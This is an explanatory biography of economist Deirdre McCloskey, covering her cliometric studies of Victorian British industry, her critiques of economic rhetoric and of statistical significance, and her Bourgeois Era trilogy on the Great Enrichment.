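# Deirdre McCloskey: an economist's career from Harvard to the Bourgeois Era trilogy

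## Harvard and Chicago to 1980: measuring the British economy

Deirdre Nansen McCloskey (born 1942) is an American economist and historian. She began her career measuring the productivity of Victorian industry and later argued that ideas, not capital or institutions, made the modern world rich. She taught at the University of Chicago from 1968 to 1980, the University of Iowa from 1980 to 1999 and the University of Illinois Chicago from 2000 to 2015. She has held the Isaiah Berlin Chair in Liberal Thought at the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization in Washington, since 2023. She published as Donald N. McCloskey until November 1995.

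### Harvard and the new economic history

McCloskey took her BA in economics at Harvard in 1964 and stayed for a doctorate. She started teaching at Chicago in 1968 and completed the doctorate in 1970. Her doctoral supervisor, the Russian-born economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron, had argued that countries which industrialize late follow a different path from the pioneers, because they rely on banks and the state to supply what the pioneers built up slowly. Her dissertation compared one pioneer, Britain, with two later industrializers, Germany and the United States.

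In the same years a group of young American economists were remaking economic history with economic theory and statistics. They called the result cliometrics, after Clio, the muse of history, or the new economic history. They typically took a claim historians had long repeated, worked out what it implied in numbers, and checked it. Robert Fogel's 1964 book on American railroads is the standard example. Most historians assumed railroads had been indispensable to American growth. Fogel estimated what it would have cost in 1890 to move the same goods by water and wagon, and found that the railroads had saved less than 5 percent of national product.

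Britain had plenty of economic historians too. In the London Review of Books, David Cannadine reviewed *The Economic History of Britain since 1700*, a textbook McCloskey edited with Roderick Floud. He recalled the field's excitement between the mid-1950s and the early 1970s, when theories of economic development led scholars to return to Britain's industrial past. But few worked in the American manner. On her website, McCloskey describes her 1973 book on iron and steel as the first to bring cliometrics to Britain.

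### The charge against the late Victorians

Between 1871 and 1913, output per person grew by 1.48 percent a year in Germany and 0.81 percent in the United Kingdom, according to Crafts (2020), in *British Relative Economic Decline in the Aftermath of German Unification*. Germany started far behind and had reached only about 74 percent of the British level by the end, but the United States had overtaken Britain. Many historians blamed the men who ran British firms, saying they lacked the vigor of their grandfathers, who had founded British industry. Brunt, in *Entrepreneurial Failure*, a set of Oxford teaching notes, lists the usual accusations: British businessmen adopted new technology late, spent too little on training, marketed poorly, and preferred the Church and the army to trade. McCloskey wrote in 1970 that few beliefs in British economic history were so well established.

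Everyone who argued that British industry had failed cited iron and steel. Britain had the world's largest iron and steel industry in the middle of the nineteenth century, but by the First World War it had become the largest importer. Phosphorus makes steel brittle, and until the late 1870s steelmakers could not use ores that contained much of it. The "basic" process then used a chemically basic furnace lining to remove the phosphorus. German firms adopted it on a large scale. British firms were slow to do so, although the East Midlands had plenty of phosphoric ore, and their slowness became the main evidence against them. If the charge of failure did not hold for iron and steel, it was unlikely to hold for British industry as a whole.

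### Measuring productivity with prices

Earlier comparisons of British and American industry had mostly measured output per worker. For the 1920s, A. W. Flux, the director of the British census of production, found that a British manufacturing worker produced half as much as an American one. But a worker with twice the machinery will produce more even if the management is no better. McCloskey wanted to measure total factor productivity, which is output per unit of all inputs, with each input weighted by its share in cost. Its growth is often called the Solow residual, after the economist Robert Solow, because it is the part of output growth left after subtracting the growth of inputs.

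Calculating productivity directly requires annual quantities of everything that went into and came out of the furnaces, and for much of the nineteenth century nobody recorded them. Antràs and Voth (2003), in *Factor prices and productivity growth during the British industrial revolution*, quote McCloskey's explanation from a later essay on the years 1780 to 1860: "We do not know annual quantities of china plates and steam coal", whereas historians can find out almost anything they like about prices. She therefore used the price dual, which calculates productivity from prices alone.

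In a competitive industry the price of a ton of steel settles at what it costs to make, including a normal return on capital. That cost depends on the prices of ore, coke, labor and so on, and on how efficiently the firm combines them. So if the price of steel falls relative to the prices of its inputs, steelmakers must be getting more out of them. For small changes:

productivity growth = weighted growth of input prices − growth of the product's price

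Suppose the prices of a steelmaker's inputs rise by 10 percent on average while the price of steel falls by 5 percent. With unchanged methods, the price of steel would have to rise by 10 percent to cover costs. It falls by 5 percent instead, so productivity has risen by about 15 percent. The exact ratio is 1.10 divided by 0.95, or 1.158, an increase of nearly 16 percent, but subtracting one percentage change from the other is accurate enough when the changes are modest.

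The method works only under competition and constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling all inputs doubles output. If a cartel is breaking up, for instance, steel gets cheaper because profits are shrinking, and the fall in price would wrongly be counted as better steelmaking. Antràs and Voth point out that the usual calculation from quantities needs the same assumptions, so the price dual is no worse in this respect. McCloskey still had to show that the market was competitive for her productivity figures to be meaningful. This is why the second chapter of *Economic Maturity and Entrepreneurial Decline* (1973), the book that grew out of her dissertation and won Harvard's David A. Wells Prize, is about monopoly power in the industry.

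### What she found in iron and steel

McCloskey concluded that British ironmasters and steelmakers had done as well on most counts as their German and American rivals. Her posted summary of the book, *Comments on McCloskey's Economic Maturity and Entrepreneurial Decline*, adds two supporting arguments. First, the British home market for steel was growing slowly, and she removed that influence from the industry's record before judging the people who ran it. Second, she calculated that adopting the basic process sooner would not have been profitable. On her account, the supposed failure was what one should expect when an economy matures early and others catch up.

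Peter Berck soon challenged her figures for iron. His *Hard Driving and Efficiency* (1978) reworked her comparison of British and American blast furnaces in 1890, which had put the British ahead. To adjust her efficiency index for ore quality, she had assumed that 1 percent more iron in the ore gave about 1 percent more output per ton of coke, but her own data gave 0.7 percent. Berck also objected to the way she had calculated percentage changes. Together, the two corrections put the Americans ahead. But Berck's own estimate, which compared the best furnaces in each country rather than the averages McCloskey had used, made the American advantage slight. He thought it too small to have any bearing on Britain's decline as an industrial power, so his correction weakened her ranking more than her argument.

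Robert Allen's results are harder to reconcile with her argument. In *Recent developments in production, cost, and index number theory*, Allen (1983) compared steelmaking in the three countries using the industrial censuses of 1907 and 1909, with figures he had first published in *International Competition in Iron and Steel, 1850–1913* (1979).

| | Britain | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
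| Tons of steel per worker per year | 47.5 | 70.6 | 84.4 |
| Tons per unit of installed horsepower per year | 9.0 | 14.6 | 7.8 |
| Total factor productivity (Britain = 100) | 100 | 115 | 115 |
| Input prices (Britain = 100) | 100 | 83 | 109 |
| Cost per ton (Britain = 100) | 100 | 72 | 95 |

The table shows why McCloskey was right to distrust output per worker. An American steelworker produced 78 percent more than a British one, yet the American industry was only 15 percent more efficient once Allen had counted the other inputs. But an efficiency lead of that size accounts for about half of Germany's cost advantage and all of America's, since American steelmakers paid wages 70 percent above the British level and still undersold Britain. The censuses did not record fuel and metal consistently, so Allen assumed that all three countries used the same amounts per ton. If British steelmakers used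 less coke or scrap, his estimate would not show it. Even so, the estimate is hard to reconcile with the note in McCloskey's list of publications that British steelmakers "continued to lead the world."

Better data could not have answered a further objection, which Brunt describes as the difference between a manager and an entrepreneur. A manager picks the best furnace for the firm as it stands, while an entrepreneur might merge three firms so that a much bigger furnace makes sense. McCloskey's tests showed that British steelmakers chose sensibly within the industry they had, but critics such as Bernard Elbaum and William Lazonick replied that somebody should have changed the industry. Her defenders could answer that company law made mergers difficult, and that an individual firm may gain nothing from a reorganization that would benefit all firms together. These points are a fair defense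 of individual businessmen, though they defend the British economy less well.

### "Did Victorian Britain Fail?"

McCloskey's 1970 article "Did Victorian Britain Fail?" extended the argument from steel to the whole economy. She concluded that the economy had grown "as rapidly as permitted by the growth of its resources" and by effective use of the available technology. Crafts divides her argument into three claims. The first is that more investment at home would have run into diminishing returns, so British industry lost little when Britons put large sums into foreign railways and bonds. The second is that competition kept firms from making serious mistakes for long. The third is that British productivity was growing about as fast as American productivity, apart from a minor slowdown after 1900, and could not have grown faster. In a companion paper, she estimated that Germany's industrialization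 had reduced Britain's national income by no more than 0.2 percent by 1913.

Derek Aldcroft, who had set out the case against British businessmen in an influential 1964 article, commented on McCloskey's growth argument, and she published a rejoinder. She also debated her findings on coal and steel with David Landes, the Harvard historian whose account of European industrialization stressed British complacency. She reprinted both exchanges in *Enterprise and Trade in Victorian Britain* (1981). Neither side changed its mind, and Landes was still arguing in 1998 that weak entrepreneurship had slowed the adoption of new technology. William Kennedy instead blamed the capital market, which in his view sent too much money abroad and too little to new industries at home. The bluntest exchange came in the *Economic History Review* in 1979, where Crafts published *Victorian Britain Did Fail* and McCloskey's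 reply, *No It Did Not*, began on the next page.

Nicholas Crafts became a leading authority on British growth, and four decades later his view had moved considerably closer to McCloskey's. Mark Koyama, reviewing Crafts's 2018 survey of the subject, wrote that Crafts "largely follows McCloskey" in clearing Edwardian Britain of economic failure. DeLong (2026) republished the review as *Nick Crafts's "Forging Ahead, Falling Behind & Fighting Back"*. Crafts's 2020 paper examines her case point by point.

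Her defense of individual businessmen has held up best. Later research found that British cotton spinners were right to keep using older spinning mules for most of their production, and that steelmakers had good reason to delay adopting the basic process. The one well-established case of an industry refusing a cheaper technology is soda manufacture, where firms kept the Leblanc process after the Solvay process had overtaken it. Those firms belonged to a cartel, which fits McCloskey's argument that competition prevented such mistakes fairly well. The record of the railways, which competed weakly and were subject to little shareholder control, fits her account less well. Crafts and his co-authors found that in 1900 the median company in a sample of 14 had costs 10.2 percent higher than necessary. That waste came to about 1 percent of GDP, several times the loss she had attributed to German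 competition.

Kennedy's argument has not held up well. Foreign investments earned enough to be worth making, and they spread investors' risks. Crafts sees no major failure in the capital market, though company accounts gave investors too little information and hostile takeovers hardly existed.

McCloskey was wrong about productivity growth, at least by the estimates now available. British output per worker grew by 2.06 percent a year from 1856 to 1873, 1.18 percent from 1873 to 1899 and 0.84 percent from 1899 to 1913. The American rate was 2.11 percent in the last quarter of the nineteenth century and 1.72 percent from 1899 to 1913. The British can still be excused, because American technology developed around cheap energy, scarce labor and a huge market, and much of it would not have been profitable in Lancashire. Crafts accepts this defense but finds it odd coming from McCloskey, because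 the standard theory she was using assumes that technology is equally available to everyone.

The deeper problem is her assumption that productivity could not have grown faster. In the growth theory of the 1960s, technical progress comes from outside the economy, and a country can only use it well or badly. Economists have since built models in which progress depends on what a country spends on research and education. If those models are right, a country can fail even if its businessmen make no mistakes. In 1910 Britain had 3,000 university students of science and technology, compared with 25,000 in Germany. Britain's share of US patents granted to foreigners fell from 34.6 percent in 1883 to 23.3 percent in 1913, while Germany's rose from 18.7 to 34.0 percent. Crafts concludes that there was no massive failure of growth but that McCloskey "surely went too far," which seems about right. She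 refuted the story about lazy grandsons but left open whether a British government with different priorities could have done better.

### Price theory at Chicago

Chicago hired McCloskey as an assistant professor of economics in 1968, promoted her to associate professor in 1973 and gave her tenure in 1975. In 1979 she also became an associate professor of history. She mainly taught price theory, Chicago's name for microeconomics and for a certain way of doing it. Students had to solve puzzles from ordinary life or history using supply, demand and opportunity cost, preferably without much algebra. She used the same approach throughout the steel book.

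The course became a textbook, *The Applied Theory of Price* (1982, revised in 1985). McCloskey places it among the classic texts of the Chicago school, with those of Milton Friedman, George Stigler and Gary Becker, but admits it was "too difficult" for undergraduates. Teachers have since used it as a source of exercises.

### Open fields

Her other large project of the Chicago years was about England's open fields. In much of medieval England, a farmer held many narrow strips scattered across the village's two or three great fields, mixed in with his neighbors' strips, rather than one compact farm. The arrangement looks wasteful because he lost time walking between strips, his neighbors' weeds and animals got into his crops, and he could not easily change what he grew without everyone else's agreement. From the eighteenth century, enclosure eliminated most of the remaining open fields. In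 1972 McCloskey applied the price dual to this change, using land rents to infer productivity. If tenants would pay more for the same land after enclosure, it was presumably producing more. Antràs and Voth cite her work as an early use of the method in economic history.

In articles of 1975 and 1976, McCloskey argued that villagers put up with scattering for centuries, despite the lost output, because it was insurance. Historians had previously pointed to a taste for equality, or to inheritance customs that split every holding among the heirs. Hail, flood, blight and birds could strike one part of a village and spare another, and a wet year could ruin the low clay but not the sandy slope. A farmer with some land in each part seldom had a wonderful harvest but seldom lost everything either, and for a family living near subsistence, avoiding ruin mattered far more. She estimated that scattering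 reduced output by roughly a tenth.

Whether a tenth of the harvest is a sensible premium depends on how closely the yields of different strips move together. In an invented example, a compact farm yields 100 bushels on average, with a standard deviation of 40, and the family goes hungry if the harvest falls below 50. If harvests follow a normal distribution, this happens about once in nine or ten years. Now suppose the farm is divided into ten scattered strips, and the correlation between the yields of any two is 0.4. Average output falls to 90 bushels, but the standard deviation falls to about 27, and the family goes hungry only about once in fourteen years. With a correlation of 0.6, the family gives up the same tenth of its grain and goes hungry as often as it would on the compact farm. The argument therefore depends on evidence about local variation in yields, which McCloskey spent years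 collecting. She was still writing on the subject during a fellowship in 1991.

Stefano Fenoaltea, another economic historian trained at Harvard, rejected the insurance explanation. He argued that a peasant afraid of famine could store grain and would not need to cut his farm into pieces. He explained scattering by the organization of work. Plowing and harvesting have to be done at the right time, which differs from one soil to the next, so a village does best if everyone moves across the land together in the right order. When every family has strips in every part of the fields, villagers have no reason to quarrel over whose land comes first and need little supervision.

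McCloskey replied that storage was too expensive. With John Nash, she later estimated the cost of holding grain from the rise in its price between one harvest and the next. The implied interest rates were so high that keeping a year's reserve would have ruined a peasant. This is a strong answer to the point about storage, but it does not address Fenoaltea's own explanation, and both accounts could be true. McCloskey's account is harder to square with the fact that in many villages the lord's land also lay in strips among those of his tenants, since lords were in little danger of starving.

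### The gold standard, and leaving Chicago

McCloskey also wrote "How the Gold Standard Worked, 1880–1913" (1976) with Richard Zecher. They argued that trade kept prices in line across countries, so gold moved to wherever people wanted to hold more money. In the textbook account, by contrast, gold flowed out of a country whose prices were too high until they fell back into line. If McCloskey and Zecher were right, the Bank of England had much less control over the world economy, or even over Britain's, than historians had supposed.

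By the end of the 1970s McCloskey had tenure and appointments in two departments. She had also begun to read about rhetoric, as Wayne Booth of Chicago's English department had suggested. Her colleagues in economics would not promote her to full professor. In 1980 she left for the University of Iowa, which made her a professor of both economics and history.

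## Iowa, 1980–1999: how economists argue and test

McCloskey stayed at Iowa for nineteen years and held the John F. Murray Chair in Economics from 1984. She remained active in economic history. She co-edited the *Journal of Economic History* from 1980 to 1986, co-founded the Cliometric Society in 1984, and served as president of the Social Science History Association in 1988–89 and of the Economic History Association in 1996–97. But much of her writing at Iowa was about how economists argue and use statistics. She also co-founded the university's Project on Rhetoric of Inquiry, where scholars from different departments studied how experts in each field persuade one another.

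### The rules of modernism

In 1983 McCloskey published "The Rhetoric of Economics" in the *Journal of Economic Literature*, and in 1985 she expanded it into a book with the same title. By rhetoric she meant all the means by which people persuade, including facts, logic, metaphor and story. She criticized the philosophy of science that economists learned as students and repeated when asked what made their subject scientific. She called it modernism and reduced it to a list of commandments: the aim of science is prediction, only a theory's observable predictions bear on its truth, introspection is not evidence, knowledge without numbers is inferior, and scientists, as scientists, have nothing to say about values. Milton Friedman, later her colleague at Chicago, had given economists the best-known version in a 1953 essay, which argued that they should judge a theory by its predictions and not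 by the realism of its assumptions.

McCloskey thought nobody could follow these rules. She borrowed one argument from the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who had pointed out that scientists never test a hypothesis in isolation. If an economist predicts that a tax cut will raise employment, and employment falls, the theory may be wrong, but so may the employment figures or the assumption that nothing else changed. The rules don't help the economist decide which to give up.

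She also argued that prediction is a strange goal for economists. Anyone who could reliably forecast the price of wheat could get rich by trading on the forecast, and the trading would move the price until the forecast was useless. She later built a book, *If You're So Smart* (1990), around what she called the American question: if you're so smart, why ain't you rich? The argument works well against stock tips but is weaker against conditional predictions, such as the claim that a rent ceiling will cause a housing shortage. Economists make these all the time, and they give traders much less to profit from.

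Her argument from history is stronger. Most younger economists accepted Keynes's theory soon after he published it in 1936, but the rules would have required them to wait some fifteen years, until someone had put it into statistical form.

In the book, McCloskey used the law of demand to show how economists make up their minds. The law is that people buy less of a thing when its price rises. Econometricians have tested it, with mixed results and much adjustment to their equations, but hardly any economist believes it because of those tests. Economists ask themselves what they would do if the price of gasoline doubled, remember the oil embargo of 1973, and know that shopkeepers cut prices to clear stock. If the law holds for ice cream, they see no reason why it should fail for houses. McCloskey thought these were good reasons, but she complained that the official rules classed most of them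 as unscientific, so economists relied on them without examining them.

She made the same point about metaphor. An economist who calls education "human capital" is comparing a person to a machine, and Gary Becker analyzed children as durable goods, like refrigerators. The theories that use these comparisons depend heavily on them. McCloskey summarizes the book as "Economists are poets/But don't know it."

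### How John Muth persuades

One chapter examines John Muth's 1961 article on rational expectations. Economists before Muth usually assumed that people forecast by projecting the past, so a farmer who got a high price for hogs one year would expect a high price the next year and raise too many. Muth proposed that people's expectations on average match the predictions of the relevant economic theory. In the 1970s Robert Lucas and others made this idea central to macroeconomics.

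Muth presented rational expectations as a scientific hypothesis to compare with data. McCloskey asked what in his article would convince an economist, and found mostly other kinds of argument. Muth appealed to consistency, arguing that economists assume people buy and sell rationally, so they should assume people forecast rationally too, and that existing models "do not assume enough rationality." He appealed to simplicity, since one rule would cover every market. He also used a version of the American question, arguing that if economists could forecast better than firms, they could make money by speculating or selling their forecasts. The data, mostly on cycles in farm prices, came late in the article and were inconclusive.

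McCloskey did not think worse of Muth for this, but she thought his difficult prose helped explain why economists took more than ten years to notice him, and she translated parts of it into plain English. She read Fogel's book on American railroads in a similar way. Fogel repeatedly chose assumptions that exaggerated what the railroads had saved, to make his small final figure more convincing, a method lawyers have used since antiquity. *An Economist Looks at His Science*, a review of her book, describes such appeals as inconsistent with the positivist method that Muth and Fogel officially accepted.

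### What she did not claim

The New York Review of Books cited McCloskey's finding that only six of the 159 full-length papers in the *American Economic Review* between 1981 and 1983 used words alone. She wrote in the book that "The Mathematization of Economics Was a Good Idea," and she was not calling for more papers without mathematics. She had spent the previous decade calculating productivity indexes.

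She objected to mathematics without measurement, and did so more forcefully in the 1990s. In *Knowledge and Persuasion in Economics* (1994) she offered a mock theorem that for any set of assumptions leading to some conclusion, a very slightly different set leads to any other conclusion you like. In trade theory, for example, a tariff usually harms the country that imposes it when many small firms compete, but can help when there are a few large firms with falling costs. Both proofs are valid, and only by measuring an industry can economists find out which one applies to it. The mock theorem is not literally true, since many economic results survive small changes in their assumptions, but it is a fair description of some theoretical literatures.

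In a 1996 lecture in Rotterdam, she listed this kind of theorizing as one of three vices of economists, along with the misuse of statistical significance and a belief in social engineering. By 1999 she had dropped social engineering from the list. Balak (2006), in *McCloskey's Rhetoric*, suspects that she had simply given up on getting that point across.

McCloskey thought some arguments were better than others. "No one believes that anything goes in argument," she wrote in *The Very Idea of Epistemology*, a chapter of the 1994 book. Her standards were ethical. She borrowed the German word *Sprachethik*, the ethics of speech, from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and asked scholars not to lie, sneer or shout, to let other people talk, and to explain themselves when asked.

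### The philosophers' objections

The 1983 article caused a stir partly because of who had written it. In an *Editors' Note*, the editors of *Economics and Philosophy* called the critique "all the more shocking" because it came from an economist with "impeccable 'orthodox' credentials." Bruce Caldwell and A. W. Coats, both historians of economic thought, published a comment in June 1984. Caldwell, who had written *Beyond Positivism* two years earlier, had no wish to defend positivism. He and Coats objected that the failure of modernism did not justify McCloskey's claim that any official method is arrogant, since other methods might be better than positivism.

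McCloskey replied in the same issue, and in *Knowledge and Persuasion* she explained her objection more carefully. She opposed Methodology with a capital M, the general rules by which one school dismisses another's work as unscientific, but not method in the ordinary sense, such as knowing how to run a regression. This version of her claim is much narrower and easier to accept.

Other critics worried that an argument can persuade people and still be wrong. Robert Solow, who edited a book on economic rhetoric with McCloskey and Arjo Klamer, found her picture of economics as a conversation "too permissive." The philosopher Alexander Rosenberg titled a 1988 article "Economics Is Too Important to Be Left to the Rhetoricians." Governments act on economists' advice, so it matters whether that advice works.

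The Finnish philosopher Uskali Mäki developed this objection in the most detail. McCloskey had said that she accepted "small-t" truth, which answers ordinary questions such as the temperature in Iowa City this afternoon, and rejected only "capital-T" Truth, the final answers that only God could know. In *Diagnosing McCloskey* (1995), Mäki tried to establish what small-t truth was. McCloskey had once agreed to the correspondence theory, in which a statement is true if it matches the world. But Mäki thought most of what she wrote was in line with a coherence theory, in which a statement is true if it fits with certain other beliefs. He read her as treating truth as whatever people come to believe through conversation.

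In that case "true" and "persuasive" mean the same thing, and any group can make its beliefs true by agreeing on them. To prevent this, McCloskey had to restrict whose agreement counts. She wrote of what persuades "well-educated participants" in a field, which Mäki called an elite theory of truth. She also required them to follow the ethics of speech, which he called an angel theory.

But McCloskey herself kept complaining that economists argued badly. If truth is what well-behaved economists would agree on, and economists do not behave well, small-t truth is as unreachable as capital-T Truth. Checking whether they behave well would take another well-behaved conversation, which would itself need checking, and so on forever. Mäki proposed separating truth from justification. In his view, a statement is true if it matches the world, and honest discussion among informed people is a good way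 to find out whether it does.

McCloskey (1995), in *Modern Epistemology against Analytic Philosophy*, called Mäki's reading "notably accurate" but refused to choose between two theories of truth, saying she held both "and while we're at it, 20 other theories." She argued that scientists check a claim against the world and against what they already believe, and that Mäki had done both in reading her. She also accused him of practicing the analytic philosophy of 1955, a date she mentions six times in her short reply, by Balak's count. Balak mostly takes her side and thinks Mäki's remedy would make McCloskey's work trivial.

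Mäki seems to have the stronger argument. He had asked what makes a conclusion true, and a list of the ways people argue doesn't answer that question. He never denied that scientists persuade one another in many ways. His remedy would also have required McCloskey to change very little, because all her findings about how economists persuade would still stand. She needed the remedy because by 1995 she had spent ten years telling most of her profession that they agreed on something false.

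### The missing loss function

McCloskey (1985) argued in *The Loss Function Has Been Mislaid* that economists were using statistical significance to decide which effects mattered, which it cannot determine. To test for significance, an economist divides an estimated effect by its standard error (a measure of how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample) and calls the result significant if the ratio is above about 2. Data at least as extreme would then turn up less than 5 percent of the time if the true effect were zero.

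Suppose economists measure the effect of two training courses on yearly earnings, in thousands of dollars. They have data on a huge number of people who took a short résumé course, but on only a few who took a welding course.

| | Résumé course | Welding course |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated effect | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| Standard error | 0.0002 | 0.3 |
| Estimate divided by standard error | 5 | 1.67 |
| 95 percent confidence interval | $0.61 to $1.39 | −$88 to $1,088 |
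| Statistically significant? | Yes | No |

The résumé course easily passes the 5 percent test, but it raises earnings by only a dollar a year. The welding course fails the test, although the best guess is that it raises earnings by $500. To choose between them, a government needs a loss function, which states how bad each kind and size of error would be. Suppose each course costs $100 per person and only the first year's earnings count. Money spent on the résumé course is then almost entirely wasted, while the welding course has an expected net gain of $400. If the study is the only evidence, there is about a 9 percent chance that the welding course does not pay for itself, a risk most governments would accept. If welding students were likely to get hurt, the government might reasonably want a bigger study first. The 5 percent rule leaves out the cost of the courses, the size of the gains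 and the risk of injury.

McCloskey took an example from Chicago, where Isaac Ehrlich, a student of Becker's, had estimated that each execution prevents seven murders. She did not believe the figure but thought it was the right kind to argue about, because seven lives saved for one taken would be a large effect if it were real. To her, it mattered little whether the estimate had passed a significance test.

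The test can also mislead economists in the other direction. The theory of purchasing power parity predicts that prices in two countries, converted at the exchange rate, will move one for one. With enough data, an estimate of 0.99 will be statistically significantly different from 1, and an economist who tests mechanically will reject a theory that is right to within 1 percent.

### Two surveys of the *American Economic Review*

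McCloskey needed to show that economists confused statistical significance with economic importance. Stephen Ziliak, a former county welfare caseworker, joined her in this work while still at Iowa, according to his CV (2018). In *The Standard Error of Regressions*, McCloskey and Ziliak (1996) used 19 questions to assess the 182 papers using regression analysis that the *American Economic Review* published in the 1980s. The questions included whether a paper discussed the size of its coefficients, whether it considered the power of its tests (their chance of detecting a real effect), and whether significance was its only measure of importance. About three-quarters of the papers did poorly, and 70 percent did not distinguish economic from statistical significance at all.

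Colleagues assured Ziliak and McCloskey that practice had since improved. In *Size Matters* (2004), they repeated their survey with 137 papers from the 1990s and concluded that practice had got worse, because 82 percent of the papers now mistook a statistically significant finding for an economically significant one. According to Mbatha and Gustafsson in *The standard error of regressions*, the full results were more mixed, with improvement on some questions, little change on others and decline on the rest.

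In a 2004 symposium on their work, Ziliak and McCloskey claimed support for the principle from Kenneth Arrow, who had criticized mechanical testing as early as 1959, and from the econometrician Clive Granger.

Hoover and Siegler (2008), in *Sound and Fury*, called the difference between statistical and economic significance "jejune and uncontroversial" and denied that economists systematically confused the two. They thought the surveys rested on inaccurate and tendentious readings of the papers. They also rejected McCloskey's demand that every test come with a loss function, which had led her to declare whole branches of time-series econometrics unscientific. They argued that a significance test, used properly, is a reasonable way to judge how precisely the data determine an estimate.

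McCloskey and Ziliak answered that their critics had conceded the logic and were disputing only whether economists already understood it. That is largely true, but the surveys were supposed to settle whether economists understood it, and they are weak evidence for figures as exact as 70 and 82 percent. Many of the 19 questions call for judgment, and the two accusers made those judgments themselves. An author who reports a significant coefficient on one page and discusses its size on another may or may not be confused. McCloskey also overreached when she claimed in 1999 that 96 percent of the best empirical economics was not science. She and Ziliak liked to cite physics as a field that does without significance tests, but particle physicists wait for a result five standard errors from zero before they announce a discovery.

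### Guinness, Zicam and the Supreme Court

In *The Cult of Statistical Significance* (2008), Ziliak and McCloskey extended the charge to medicine, psychology and other fields. Their hero is William Sealy Gosset, who invented the *t* test while working for the Guinness brewery and cared about what an error would cost in beer and money. Their villain is Ronald Fisher, who popularized the 5 percent rule and left those costs out of it. Times Higher Education's review of the book credits Gosset with introducing the loss function, though Abraham Wald developed most of the formal theory a generation later.

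One of their medical cases is the painkiller Vioxx. In a trial reported in 2003, five patients taking Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with one taking an older drug. The researchers treated the difference as not statistically significant. The manufacturer withdrew Vioxx in 2004 after another trial confirmed the danger.

Aris Spanos, an econometrician, accepted that the problem was real but not Ziliak and McCloskey's solution. Spanos (2008) writes in his *Review of Stephen T. Ziliak and Deirdre N. McCloskey's The cult of statistical significance* that they wanted to measure "oomph," the possible or expected loss or gain. He prefers to ask how large an effect the data give good grounds for inferring, which an investigator can answer without estimating losses or gains. This suits a researcher whose readers will use the result for many different purposes, though a brewer or a drug regulator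 still has to consider the possible losses.

The argument reached the US Supreme Court in *Matrixx v. Siracusano*. Matrixx sold a cold remedy called Zicam and had received reports that some users lost their sense of smell. Investors sued the company for hiding the reports. Matrixx replied that it had no duty to disclose them, because there were too few to be statistically significant. McCloskey and Ziliak filed a brief supporting the investors in November 2010.

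In March 2011 the Court ruled unanimously for the investors. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that doctors and regulators act on evidence that is not statistically significant, so a reasonable investor might care about it too. A company could not use significance as a bright-line rule for what to disclose. But the mere existence of reports of adverse events was not enough, she wrote, and courts must consider their source, content and context. The Court agreed with McCloskey and Ziliak that a finding can matter without being statistically significant, but its ruling concerns securities law and does not govern how scientists test.

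### Economists' practice since

In 2016 the American Statistical Association warned that statistical significance does not measure the size or importance of an effect. In 2019 the editors of a special issue of its journal *The American Statistician* proposed dropping the phrase "statistically significant." The *American Economic Review* now tells authors to report standard errors and leave out the asterisks that used to mark significant results.

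Economists still seek statistically significant results, however. In *Methods Matter* (2020), Abel Brodeur, Nikolai Cook and Anthony Heyes studied more than 21,000 tests from 25 leading economics journals. They found signs that researchers and journals were selecting results that just passed the significance threshold, especially in studies using instrumental variables, a common technique for separating cause from correlation.

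This selection makes McCloskey's advice to look at the size of an effect harder to follow. John Ioannidis, Tom Stanley and Hristos Doucouliagos (2017), in *The Power of Bias in Economics Research*, examined about 64,000 estimates from 159 areas of economics. The median power was 18 percent or less, and nearly 80 percent of the reported effects were exaggerated, typically by a factor of two. To see how this happens, suppose the welding course raises earnings by $500 and many economists study it, each with a standard error of $300. If journals print only significant results, they will publish only estimates above about $588. These will average around $800, so a reader who ignores the asterisks and looks only at the size of the effect will still be misled.

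## Illinois Chicago, 2000–2016: the Bourgeois Era trilogy

McCloskey moved to the University of Illinois Chicago in 2000 as professor of economics and of history. She also became professor of English in 2004 and of communication in 2006, and kept all four titles until she retired in 2015. From 2001 she also taught for two months a year at Erasmus University Rotterdam, in philosophy and in art and cultural studies, and she stayed for all of 2005–06. From 2009 to 2013 she was a visiting professor of economic history at Gothenburg, usually for a month in the summer.

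Her main project in these years was *The Bourgeois Era*, a history and defense of the commercial middle class. Her profile at the University of Illinois Chicago still describes it as a "six-volume tome." In October 2010, with the second volume about to appear, she expected to write two more. By 2014 she had settled on three in all, and she used the heading "A tetralogy is an abomination" to announce a podcast about the last one.

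*The Bourgeois Virtues* (2006) argues that commercial life can exercise all seven traditional Western virtues: prudence, justice, courage, temperance, faith, hope and love. McCloskey thought economists had kept only prudence, the sensible pursuit of one's own interest, and she nicknamed their model of a person Max U, because he only maximizes utility. Someone who opens a restaurant needs prudence, but she also needs courage to risk her savings, justice in dealing with her suppliers, and some affection for the people she works with. McCloskey's example of prudence on its own is piracy, which two economists had blamed for the weak business culture of the Bahamas. The book's claim is modest, since it is much easier to show that a merchant can be good than to show that markets make people better.

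*Bourgeois Dignity* (2010) argues that the usual material causes cannot explain why the modern world is rich. *Bourgeois Equality* (2016) offers her own explanation, that between 1600 and 1848 people in northwestern Europe began to speak of traders and inventors with respect and to leave them free to try things. She calls this change the Bourgeois Revaluation and holds that it preceded and caused modern growth. She told Folguera (2026), in the interview *Deirdre McCloskey desmonta los mitos de la izquierda*, that people had always admired the same virtues, but the rest of society came to regard the bourgeoisie differently. She now prefers the word "innovism" to "capitalism" because she thinks new ideas, not accumulated capital, made people rich.

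### How large was the Great Enrichment?

The Great Enrichment is McCloskey's name for the large rise in real income per person since about 1800. Her case against other explanations depends on how large the rise was, but her figures vary a good deal. Some of the confusion comes from mixing multiples with percentages. An income that rises from $2 to $50 a day is 25 times as large, an increase of 2,400 percent. An increase of 3,000 percent makes an income 31 times as large.

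| Her figure | Multiple | Place and period |
|---|---|---|
| $3 to $30 or $32 a day | 10 to 11 | World average, 1800 to about 2010 |
| 2,000 percent | 21 | "Bourgeois countries," the two centuries to 2010 |
| $3 to over $100 a day | Over 33 | World in 1800, compared with rich countries in 2010 |
| 3,000 percent | 31 | World average, 1776 to 2025 |
| "Upwards of a hundred" | 100 or more | Rich countries, allowing for better goods |

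The 3,000 percent figure does not fit the others. McCloskey applies it to the whole world, but starting from $3 a day it would give the average person $93 a day, almost three times the world average she gave in 2013. It fits the rich countries much better. The University of Glasgow's *History shows importance of strong foundations as AI booms* uses her term and puts the rise in average income at a factor of 15.

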